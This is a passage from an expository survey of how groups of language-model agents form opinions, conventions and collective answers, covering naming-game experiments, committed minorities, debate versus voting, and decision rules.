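More capable models appear to prevail mostly because they are right more often and are harder to talk out of their answers. When Zhao and colleagues made persuaders defend wrong answers, stronger models were hardly more persuasive than weaker ones. The main exception is the debates on contested topics, which larger models won although neither side was correct. This may be because the neutral agent compared the arguments directly and had no answer of its own to defend.

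Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, put the roles of peer and receiver into one formula, based on nine pairings of a receiving model with a different peer:

gain from debate ≈ κ × peer's advantage × receiver's reception

The peer's advantage is how much better it does than the receiver on the same task, reception is how readily the receiver adopts what the peer offers, and κ is a constant. The receiver therefore gains little if it ignores the peer or if the peer knows no more than it does. The formula describes honest peers. When Nilayam and colleagues gave an influential peer an adversarial role, the gain disappeared, and the group could end up less accurate than a group of copies of a single model.

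## Opinions and conventions where no answer is correct

When agents choose a name, take a position on gun control or divide a budget, they have no correct answer to check one another's reasoning against. These cases come closest to showing what a group of agents prefers or aims at, and the group could reach its choice in three ways. One member may dominate, so that the group adopts that member's initial view. A committed minority, meaning a few agents that never change their view, may win over the rest. Or all members may lean the same way, and the group then moves in that direction without a leader.

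### Swapping opinions and swapping models

Suppose three agents have to name a newly discovered moon either Aster or Briar. Agent 1 runs on model P and starts with Aster, while Agents 2 and 3 run on model Q and start with Briar. After discussion, the group chooses Aster, so something besides the initial majority affected the outcome. Model P may have more influence than model Q, Agent 1 may have an instruction never to change its view, or both models may lean towards "Aster".

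Two more runs can distinguish between these explanations. In one, the experimenter swaps the initial opinions. In the other, Agents 1 and 2 exchange models but keep their initial opinions. Any instruction stays with Agent 1. The last three columns show which name should win under each explanation.

| Run | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | P dominates | Agent 1 is committed | Shared leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
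| Original | P, Aster | Q, Briar | Q, Briar | Aster | Aster | Aster |
| Opinions swapped | P, Briar | Q, Aster | Q, Aster | Briar | Briar | Aster |
| Models swapped | Q, Aster | P, Briar | Q, Briar | Briar | Aster | Aster |

Results vary from run to run, so the experimenter would repeat each arrangement many times and compare how often Aster wins. A positional advantage, such as speaking first, would produce the same pattern as a committed agent, because it also stays with Agent 1. If all the agents use the same model, swapping models between them changes nothing, so the experimenter has to replace the model for the whole group. If that changes the outcome and changing the initial opinions does not, the leaning comes from the model.

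### How a convention forms

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied groups with no initial opinions. In their naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and its prompt does not mention a wider group.

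Groups of 24 copies of one model soon agreed on a single letter. With ten letters available, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took no more than 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took somewhat longer. Groups settled on some letters more often than others. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, Llama 3 groups consistently settled on A, which agents already preferred on their first move.

In other cases, the first move did not predict the result. The researchers reduced the choice to Q and M and compared memoryless agents' first choices with the results of 40 games.

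| Model | First choices for M | Games won by M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore describe a collective bias, a preference that appears in the group but not in agents tested alone. The evidence is strong for the Llama models but weaker for Claude, where chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Llama 3 agents leaned very slightly towards Q on their first move, but the group chose M every time, so it can't simply have amplified their initial preference.

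The bias comes from how agents respond to mixed experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched its partner once repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. After two failures, agents favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, M's overall share had risen to 56%, so agents met it more often, and each successful match reinforced it.

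A version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions also came to prefer one of two random strings that it had initially chosen about equally often. Instruction training therefore can't be the only source of the bias.

### Committed minorities

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. The table shows how many of these agents were needed to convert the whole group.

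| Model (group size) | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (48) | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B (24) | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24) | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B (24) | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In the Llama groups, a minority needed fewer members to change the convention if it promoted the favoured letter M than if it promoted Q. In the Claude groups, which had shown little or no collective bias, the minority had to be 21% of the group whichever letter it promoted. That is close to the 25% threshold in a similar experiment with people. In the Llama 2 groups, those promoting the change sometimes had to make up two thirds of the group.

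Comparisons between models are rough. Llama 3 agents stored only their last three encounters instead of five, so a new letter could fill their memories sooner, and the researchers ran only three trials with Llama 3. For the other models, they counted a minority as successful only if it converted the group within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

These agents won without giving any arguments. The rewards helped them, because any agent that met a committed agent lost points unless it played the same letter. A debate usually has no such penalty for disagreeing.

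A threshold also depends on how agents update their views. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, where agents moved part of the way towards each opinion they heard, the majority's average view shifted smoothly as the share of committed agents rose from 5% to 40%. No tipping point appeared, and the paper proves that its update rule cannot produce one.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also let groups that had agreed on Q or on M keep playing without any committed agents, in effect swapping the initial opinions. Groups of three of the four models kept the letter they had started with. Llama 3.1 groups kept M but abandoned Q at once. A shared leaning can therefore decide the outcome when agents start without a view, as it did for Llama 3, but be too weak to change an existing agreement.

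### Larger groups and smaller accidents

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the same three researchers and a fourth (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examined how this bias changes with group size. They tested four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1) on eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". An agent that remembers five encounters with two possible words can have 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, they recorded the probability that the model would choose either word, then ran the game with those probabilities instead of calling the model every time. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results.

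The simulation uses only a single agent's responses, yet it reproduces the collective bias. So the bias is present in the individual agent, and "absent from individuals" means only that a test of the agent's first choice can't reveal it.

Interaction between agents sometimes strengthened an initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where agents had started out neutral. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups running on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Changing the model for the whole group therefore changed the outcome. Swapping the agents' opinions was not possible, since they began without any.

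Larger groups chose their favoured word more reliably. The table shows the results for GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African".

| Agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

One lucky match can decide the game in a group of three, but in a large group chance matches largely cancel out and a small, consistent preference prevails. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 52% of the time will produce a majority of heads in 53% of series of three tosses but in about 90% of series of 1,001. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on three agents may therefore miss a preference that would decide the outcome among a thousand.

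To explain what happens in very large groups, Flint and colleagues track the share of agents xₖ that hold each possible memory k:

rate of change of xₖ = −xₖ + Σ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of memories i and j, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the second counts those that arrive at it. A consensus is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the favoured word had a stable consensus or both words did. If both are stable, a group that starts with the disfavoured word can keep it, as happened with three of the models in the earlier experiment. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable, and large groups never settled.

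*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely agents were to choose an option given the group's current split. It described the result with two numbers: a majority force, which is the pull towards the prevailing opinion, and a bias towards one option. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, while the bias tended to shrink. Larger groups should therefore be at least as likely as smaller ones to keep the opinion of their starting majority. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite effect of size in the naming game, because the agents there had no starting majority to preserve.

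### Why averaging needs a bias term

Language models bring their own positions to contested topics. The DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models cannot represent this, because in both, a group whose members all start at complete disagreement (−1 on a scale from −1 to 1) stays there, but groups of language models drift away from such starting points.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, therefore added a fixed opinion b towards which all agents move:

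new opinion = λₛ × own current opinion + λₙ × average of peers + λ₀ × own initial opinion + λ_b × b

The four weights add up to one. The researchers ran groups of 30 agents on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, with climate change, vaccines and gun control as topics. They varied the mix of initial opinions in each group and used a separate program to score each post. Adding the bias term reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. It helped in every combination of language model and topic except Gemma on climate change, where the simpler models already fitted well.

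The fitted weights show how little the starting point mattered. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, λ₀ was 0.038, λ_b was 0.289 and b was 0.85. If all agents start with the same opinion s, they stay together, and their opinion x stops changing when:

x = (λ₀ s + λ_b b) ÷ (λ₀ + λ_b) ≈ 0.12 s + 0.75

A group that starts at −1 therefore ends at about 0.63, and one that starts at +1 ends at 0.87. The initial opinions together have 12% of the weight in the outcome and the shared bias has 88%. For Qwen3 on the same topic, λ₀ was zero, so a group would end at 0.64 wherever it started. The weight on initial opinions did not exceed 0.04 in any combination, although the prompts repeatedly restated each agent's assigned stance.

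Peers had little influence in some of these groups. Their weight was 0.004 for Llama 3.1 on gun control, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3 on vaccines. For several combinations of language model and topic, a predictive model that left out the peers predicted the outcome best. Agents in these groups might have drifted to the same position alone, and a self-reflection control could test this. In the naming game, by contrast, the bias became visible only after agents had mixed experiences with their partners.

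Probine and colleagues varied both the initial opinions and the model, but only between homogeneous groups. By the logic of the swap test, their results suggest a shared leaning rather than a dominant member. The researchers warn against reading b as a conviction, because it may also reflect the prompts or the scoring program. Before an agent's first post, its score was based on the text of its instructions, so part of the apparent drift might come from a difference in style between instructions and posts.

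Two other experiments point to shared leanings. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, pairs of agents typically moved towards a particular opinion on each topic, usually within the first round, and agents that started further from it moved more. Agents generally grew closer together, but Grok was an exception. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) had agents decide whether a project should receive full, partial or no funding. He attributed their exchanges to caution about funding, ethical concerns and a tendency to seek consensus.

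### Agreeing with the statement as worded

Probine and colleagues tested nine combinations, and b was on the side of agreement in all of them. The models may have favoured those positions, or they may tend to agree with whatever statement they discuss.

*Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025, *EPJ Data Science*) found that groups of agents consistently converged towards agreement with the statement they were debating. The debates concerned the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after its crew has replaced every part. Over several rounds, each agent heard a peer's argument and could accept, reject or ignore it. Agents were more likely to accept an opinion if it was more favourable to the statement than their own. They did not accept everything they heard, nor did they listen only to peers with similar views.

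A small asymmetry of this kind is enough to decide the outcome. Suppose that in each round every agent hears one random peer. An agent that disagrees with the statement is won over by an agreeing peer 60% of the time, while the reverse happens 40% of the time. If a is the share of agents that agree, the expected change per round is:

a × (1 − a) × (0.6 − 0.4)

In any mixed group, the share of agents who hold this view grows. If 20% hold it at first, the share rises by about 3 percentage points in the first round and keeps growing until the initial minority wins. The same view would have won if the other agents had been the ones holding it, so the minority doesn't win because its members are committed or especially persuasive.

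An experimenter has to reverse the statement to test whether agents' answers depend on their view of the ship or on the wording. Swapping opinions or models would not show this. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, presents agents with the statement that the ship "is still the same ship". A group that simply tends to agree should accept both this statement and the opposite one, that it is a different ship.

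Cau and Pansanella also found that agents often produced fallacious arguments, which measurably influenced their peers. Fallacies of relevance (arguments that do not bear on the question) and of credibility (arguments that rest on someone's standing) had the clearest effect. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the study, contrasts this with research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which false dilemmas and misrepresentations of the opponent were the most common fallacies. It also suggests that the agents might be sycophantic, an interpretation that the published title rejects. The influence of fallacies is hard to separate from the drift towards agreement, because an agent may accept a bad argument mainly for its conclusion. Researchers could separate the two by offering agents sound and fallacious arguments for the same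 position.

### Small errors in putting beliefs into words

A group can also drift when its members don't lean either way on the topic. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a program stored each agent's belief as a probability. One call to a language model turned that number into a comment, and another turned the comment back into a number for the listeners. The program then moved each listener's belief part of the way towards that number. The same rule updated every belief, so differences between models could come only from how they wrote and read the comments.

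Groups of 20 agents discussed an invented policy question for 20 rounds, starting from an average belief of 0.50. The table shows the final beliefs of groups of easily swayed agents.

| Model | Final consensus |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

Individual messages were fairly accurate. The number listeners received correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with the speaker's belief. But a correlation can be high even if every reading is slightly too low, and one-sided errors accumulated in the Claude and Llama groups. The GPT models' errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

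Replacing the model changed the outcome even though the agents' initial beliefs had the same average. Someone who saw only the conversation could easily have concluded that the Llama agents had persuaded one another to reject the policy.

### Leanings in mixed groups

Flint Ashery and colleagues, Flint and colleagues, and Probine and colleagues all used groups made up of a single model, so their results cannot show whether one model dominates others. The best evidence of dominance comes from the mixed-model naming game, in which larger models usually prevailed even though the labels were random strings. On contested topics, each model also has its own leaning, which can make the swap test's results misleading.

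Suppose model P leans towards "Aster" and hardly responds to its peers, while model Q has no leaning and is easily swayed. Even if P starts with "Briar", it drifts back to Aster and the others follow. The group then chooses Aster in all three runs of the test, just as it would if both models leaned that way. A fourth run, with all three agents on model Q, would distinguish the two cases. If Aster loses its advantage in that run, P dominated the group through its leaning rather than its initial opinion.

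## Majority errors and the decision rule

When agents lean the same way on a question of opinion, the group adopts the view its members already favored. On a question with a correct answer, the agents can share a leaning toward a wrong one. Whether the group then answers wrongly depends partly on the decision rule, which determines how much each agent counts. Three hesitant agents defeat two confident ones under some rules but not others.

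### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how often a majority is right when voters choose between two options. He assumed that all voters are right with the same probability and that their errors are independent. If five agents are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

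The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways in which exactly three and exactly four of the five agents can be right, respectively. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives about 0.32, so the group is less accurate than any of its members. As the number of voters grows, the group's accuracy approaches 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

Agents that are each right less than half the time can form a group that is right more than half the time if there are more than two options and their errors are spread across the wrong ones. Suppose five agents each choose Jupiter, the correct answer, with probability 0.4 and each of three other planets with probability 0.2. If ties are broken at random, the most frequent answer is right 51% of the time. If every mistaken agent chooses Saturn instead, the group is right only 32% of the time, although each agent is as accurate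 as before.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for N independent copies of a model and K options. The probability that a vote finds the correct answer is at least:

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), if N > K/Δ²

Here Δ is the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most likely wrong one. In the example with scattered errors, Δ is 0.2 and K is 4, so the guarantee applies only to groups of more than 100 agents. With 1,000 agents, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds 99%. The formula gives no guarantee for groups of five, so researchers have to measure how well small groups vote through experiments.

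### The martingale theorem

Condorcet's voters do not talk to one another. Choi and colleagues study the effect of conversation using the weighted-belief model from their work on identity bias. All agents start with the same weights and read all responses. After each round, an agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every response that contains it, including the agent's own.

Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 3 on Jupiter and 2 on Saturn, so each has a 60% belief in Jupiter and answers Jupiter 60% of the time. The table shows how one exchange can change that belief.

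| Agents that answer Jupiter | Probability | New weights | New belief in Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 and 2 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 and 3 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 and 4 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 and 5 | 37.5% |

Multiplying each new belief by its probability and adding up the results gives 60%, the belief the agents started with. This is no coincidence. Let p be the belief in the correct answer, W the total weight and n the number of responses. The weight on the correct answer is then pW, the agents give that answer np times on average, and:

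expected new belief = (pW + np) ÷ (W + n) = p

On average, the share of responses that give the correct answer equals the probability of that answer under the beliefs that produced them, so the responses carry no new information about which answer is correct. This is true in every later round, regardless of what happened before, so the belief is a martingale.

The theorem describes how individual agents behave on average over many debates. A single group can still drift a long way towards either planet, and the accuracy of the group's vote can change. In this model, a vote among the three agents is right 64.8% of the time before any exchange and 64.2% of the time after one exchange, when the agents draw new answers. Each agent is as accurate as before on average, but all three have read the same responses, so a misleading first round misleads them all.

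### Where the theorem lapses

The proof requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents whose responses it reads, itself included. Copies that all read one another meet this condition, and so do agents that read only their own responses, as in a self-reflection control. The model therefore implies that reconsidering alone does not make agents more accurate on average, but it did make the GPT-4o agents that Hao and colleagues tested more accurate on disputed questions.

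The condition can fail when agents read different peers. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the middle agent reads both neighbours but the outer two do not read each other. Each starts with a belief of 50% and a total weight of 2. If only Agent 1 gives the correct answer, the new beliefs are 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent's belief is 40%, but the agents it reads average 38%, so its belief will tend to fall in the next round. The theorem no longer applies in this case, though that does not make debate helpful. In tests with sparse networks on formal logic questions, average accuracy from one round to the next stayed within about two points of what the theorem predicts.

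In a mixed group, debate can raise or lower average accuracy. Suppose one agent puts 9 of its 10 units of weight on the correct answer and another puts 1 of its 2 there, so their average belief in that answer is 70%. Together they give 1.4 correct answers on average. After debate, the first agent's expected belief falls to 86.7% and the second's rises to 60%, which brings the average to 73.3%. The average rises because the more accurate agent has more total weight, so its belief moves less. If that agent instead puts only 1 of its 10 units on the correct answer, the average falls from 30% to 26.7%. When both agents have the same total weight and read all responses, the more accurate agent's expected belief falls by exactly as much as the other's rises, so the average stays the same.

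The model also doesn't account for the reasons agents give, so a correct answer with a convincing derivation counts the same as a wrong answer with none. If agents give correct answers even slightly more weight, their expected belief in the correct answer rises.

Choi and colleagues tested how much such a bias could help in groups of five Qwen2.5-7B agents that debated for five rounds. Ordinary debate averaged 70.8% accuracy over seven sets of questions. When the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers, accuracy rose to 82.9%. They also tried two methods that didn't use the key. Letting agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority gave 75.2%, and making agents adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time gave 75.8%. Neither reached the 76.9% of a plain vote without debate.

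### Votes before and after debate

The main experiments in *Debate or Vote* compared several forms of debate with a vote over the initial answers. The table shows average accuracy over the seven sets. Each debate ran for two rounds and ended with a majority vote. In the sparse network, each agent read only some of its peers' responses. In the centralised version, one agent read the others' responses and wrote the updated answer.

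| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, all agents read all others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, sparse network | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate, centralised | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote leads only because of the two sets of maths problems. On the other five sets, debate in which all agents read one another averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. For Llama, the vote was still ahead on those five sets. In smaller tests with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, this form of debate and the vote were within about 1.5 points of each other.

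Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of individual agents and describe the curves as essentially flat, as the theorem predicts. Most were, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% in round 1 to 40% in round 5. The curves begin at round 1, so they don't show the effect of the first exchange. A single Qwen agent solved 81% of the arithmetic problems without debate, while the debating agents averaged 54% in round 1, so that exchange seems to have lowered accuracy sharply.

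Part of that damage may come from the protocol's token limit. The protocol cut responses off after 512 tokens and counted an agent as wrong if it had not yet stated its answer. When Batra and colleagues applied the same limit to a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, between 28% and 50% of responses were cut off.

The answer extraction method can even change whether voting or debate scores higher. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.0% with voting and 88.7% with debate when agents had to answer in a fixed format. With the extraction method of Du and colleagues, it scored 67.0% with voting and 75.3% with debate. Some of debate's advantage in early studies may therefore have come from responses that were easier to parse automatically.

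### Why copies settle on the majority view

An earlier theory suggests that debate among similar models amplifies the majority opinion. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) assumes that a model infers an underlying idea, or "concept", from the question and the responses, and then answers according to it. For each response, the model multiplies a concept's weight by the probability that a model with that concept would have given that response.

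Suppose the question alone makes an agent favour Jupiter over Saturn by 4 to 1, and each response in favour of Saturn is twice as likely if Saturn is right than if Jupiter is. Two such responses make the odds even, three make them 2 to 1 for Saturn, and ten make them 256 to 1. Doubling the odds with each response would be justified if the peers had reached Saturn independently. But if the peers are copies that share a misconception, the agent counts one repeated mistake as ten pieces of evidence.

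Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the leading idea approaches zero. If many responses share an idea, it eventually outweighs the other responses and the question. They also show that the agents' average accuracy declines as more of them share a misconception. The first two results concern very large groups and do not establish how strong the effect is among three or five agents. All three results depend on the assumption that the question and responses influence an answer only through the idea an agent infers from them.

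These results are compatible with the martingale theorem. Average accuracy can stay the same while each group moves towards its own majority, because gains in groups that lean towards the correct answer can offset losses in groups that lean towards a wrong one.

As a remedy, Estornell and Liu propose editing the responses between rounds, for example by passing on only those that differ most from one another. A minority view then makes up more of what each agent reads. They report improvements on four question sets with GPT, Llama and Mistral models. The method limits how often an error can be repeated, but it could also remove several sound arguments for the same correct answer.

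### More agreement, including on errors

Batra and colleagues measured both effects in groups of three copies that debated for three rounds. They compared each debate with a vote over the initial answers and with a self-reflection control of the same length. The table covers multiple-choice questions that had a known answer and received a readable response from every agent.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
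|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain over the initial vote, in points | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Increase in wrong unanimity over self-reflection, in points | 3.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Initial majority confirmed | 76% | 73% | 83% |

The gain in accuracy was about one point in two models and within chance in Llama. Batra and colleagues describe the vote as matched to debate in computation, but it uses only the three initial answers, whereas a three-round debate produces twelve responses. The self-reflection control does match debate in computation, and debate clearly outperformed it only in Llama, which became less accurate when it reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues also found that debate did not improve majority accuracy over self-reflection with GPT-4o.

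Wrong unanimity means that all three agents give the same incorrect answer. With Llama, it occurred on 11.8% of questions after self-reflection and 19.2% after debate. Accuracy and wrong unanimity can rise together because a two-to-one majority for a wrong answer already counts as an error. If the third agent switches to that answer, wrong unanimity rises but accuracy stays the same, and users no longer see any disagreement. A system that sends only disputed answers to a person for review would then miss the error.

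The last row of the table covers questions on which the agents first split two to one and ended up unanimous. In most cases the third agent joined the other two. But the majority's answer would win 67% of the time even if one of the three agents, picked at random, always persuaded the others, and only Gemma's result is clearly above that. Much of the majority's advantage here may therefore arise because the persuasive agent was twice as likely to be in the majority.

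A wrong majority becoming fixed was a greater danger in debate than a correct majority being overturned. When the initial majority was wrong, all three agents ended the debate with that wrong answer 76% of the time in both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% and 43% respectively when the agents reconsidered alone. In Qwen and Gemma, the initial majority prevailed about equally often in groups that ended up right and in groups that ended up wrong, so debates did not usually go wrong by overturning a correct majority.

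### Effective independent voters

Three agents that always make the same mistakes are worth no more than one. To express how far a group has moved in that direction, Batra and colleagues score each answer as right or wrong and estimate r, the correlation between the agents' scores. The number of effective independent voters is:

3 ÷ (1 + 2r)

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. The average of n independent scores has 1/n the variance of a single score. If each pair of scores has correlation r, the variance shrinks only by a factor of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), so this number replaces n.

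| Correlation r | Effective voters among three agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

Adding agents helps little once r is high. At a correlation of r = 0.5, a group of any size has fewer than two effective voters, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r.

The researchers also ran longer debates, of twelve rounds, on a subset of 600 questions. When a question had a known answer and the agents initially disagreed, the three agents' votes after debate were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, depending on the model. After twelve rounds of self-reflection, they were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Between 94% and 99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous after debate, compared with about 36% after self-reflection.

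Every group in this comparison began with a disagreement, so agreement was almost bound to rise. The self-reflection control is therefore needed to show how much of the rise came from reading peers. Some of these estimates are based on few cases. For Qwen, only about 45 groups with a known answer remained in the last round.

A group with few effective voters can still be accurate, but a further vote can correct few of its errors. If all three agents came to agree on the correct answer to 95% of the questions and on a wrong answer to the rest, they would have only one effective voter. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they instead all copy one answer on 95% of questions and answer independently on the rest, r is 0.95, the group has 1.03 effective voters, and its majority is right 70.4% of the time.

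### One split under several rules

Suppose five agents end a debate with three choosing A, each with a stated confidence of 0.55, and two choosing B, each with 0.95. Every row of the table uses the same agents, answers and reasons.

| Decision rule | Group answer | Who could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A, by 3 to 2 | Any A agent, by switching to B |
| Confidence-weighted vote | B, by 1.90 to 1.65 | Either B agent, by stating a confidence below 0.70 |
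| Consensus of more than two thirds | None yet | Either B agent, by joining A, or any two A agents, by both joining B |
| Unanimity | None yet | Any agent can block a decision |
| Final judge | A or B | The judge |

Under majority vote, confidence has no effect, and any one of the three agents answering A could change the result by switching answers. Weighting votes by confidence gives that power to the two agents answering B instead. Requiring unanimity protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also rewards agents that refuse to change their answers, because the others can end the discussion only by agreeing with them.

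Which answer is more likely to be correct depends on whether the agents' stated confidence matches their accuracy. If it does, and if the agents err independently and A and B are the only options, the evidence for B is (0.95 ÷ 0.05)² = 361 and the evidence for A is (0.55 ÷ 0.45)³ ≈ 1.8. The odds are then almost 200 to 1 in favour of B, and a simple majority vote discards nearly all of that evidence. But Ji found that GPT-5.5 Chat agents with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right only about 58% of the time. If that is also true of the two B agents, the odds are nearly even.

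Designers can correct for agents' general overconfidence before weighting their votes. Tillmann reports that when Chen and colleagues compared voting methods, weighting votes by corrected confidence did slightly better than weighting them by stated confidence or taking an ordinary majority vote. Correction can lower exaggerated confidence figures, but it cannot help when an agent is equally confident whether right or wrong, because weighting that agent's vote by its confidence only adds noise.

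A judge can examine the agents' reasons instead of counting votes or relying on confidence. Tillmann reports that Xiong and colleagues used a judge only when their agents had failed to agree, and that it outperformed a majority vote. The drawback is that the result then depends on one agent's biases, such as a preference for the response in a certain position. A language model acting as judge may also be swayed by the number of agents on each side, as the deciding agents were in experiments by Ko and colleagues. It would then often repeat the majority's answer.

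Tillmann concludes from Arrow's impossibility theorem that no optimal decision rule can exist. But the theorem is about combining people's preferences into a ranking while meeting several standards of fairness. When a question has a correct answer, a designer can rank rules by accuracy, and one may well be the best for a given group and task.

### Voting and consensus compared

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven decision rules in otherwise identical debates. Each group had three agents with different expert personas, all running on Llama 3 8B. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on the solutions they had proposed. If the vote was tied, they discussed for another round. Under the consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended when more than half,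 more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed on one solution, depending on the rule.

The table shows average accuracy, except on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where it shows the average word overlap between the given and correct answers. StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning and MuSR consists of long murder mysteries. The single agent reasoned step by step.

| Questions | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
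|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues report that consensus scored 2.8 points higher on average on the first three sets, which test knowledge, while voting scored 13.2 points higher on the last three, which test reasoning. The advantage of voting varied widely, from 26 points on MuSR and 13 on SQuAD to almost nothing on StrategyQA. On two of the three knowledge sets, the advantage of consensus was no larger than the usual variation between runs.

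The researchers suggest that voting preserves several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes agents check the same statement repeatedly. On SQuAD, consensus did better on questions that the text does not answer, which fits the idea that repeated checking is a safeguard. But they did not test either explanation directly, and the rules also changed the length of the discussion. Groups took 3.38 rounds on average to decide by vote, partly because they were not allowed to vote earlier, and 1.42 to reach consensus. Groups that reach consensus after one or two rounds may often be accepting an early proposal, in which case the rule gives extra weight to whoever speaks first.

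Approval voting can fail when agents are too agreeable. Each agent could vote for as many solutions as it liked, and many approved all of them. The resulting ties prevented a decision in 59% of cases. Ranked voting and a rule that gave each agent 25 points to distribute made agents choose between solutions, and groups using these rules did about as well as groups with one vote per agent.

Another test on StrategyQA varied the number of agents and the number of discussion rounds before a one-agent-one-vote decision. Accuracy tended to rise slightly as the number of agents increased from one to ten, and to fall slightly as the number of rounds increased from one to ten. Both trends fit the idea that voting benefits from different answers and that discussion makes answers more similar.

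Having every agent draft a solution before reading the others' raised scores by up to 3.3 points, and limiting communication between rounds of improvement raised them by up to 7.4. Du and colleagues' protocol already includes independent drafts, but in a debate where agents take turns, they keep later agents from starting with the first agent's answer.

### When to overturn a majority

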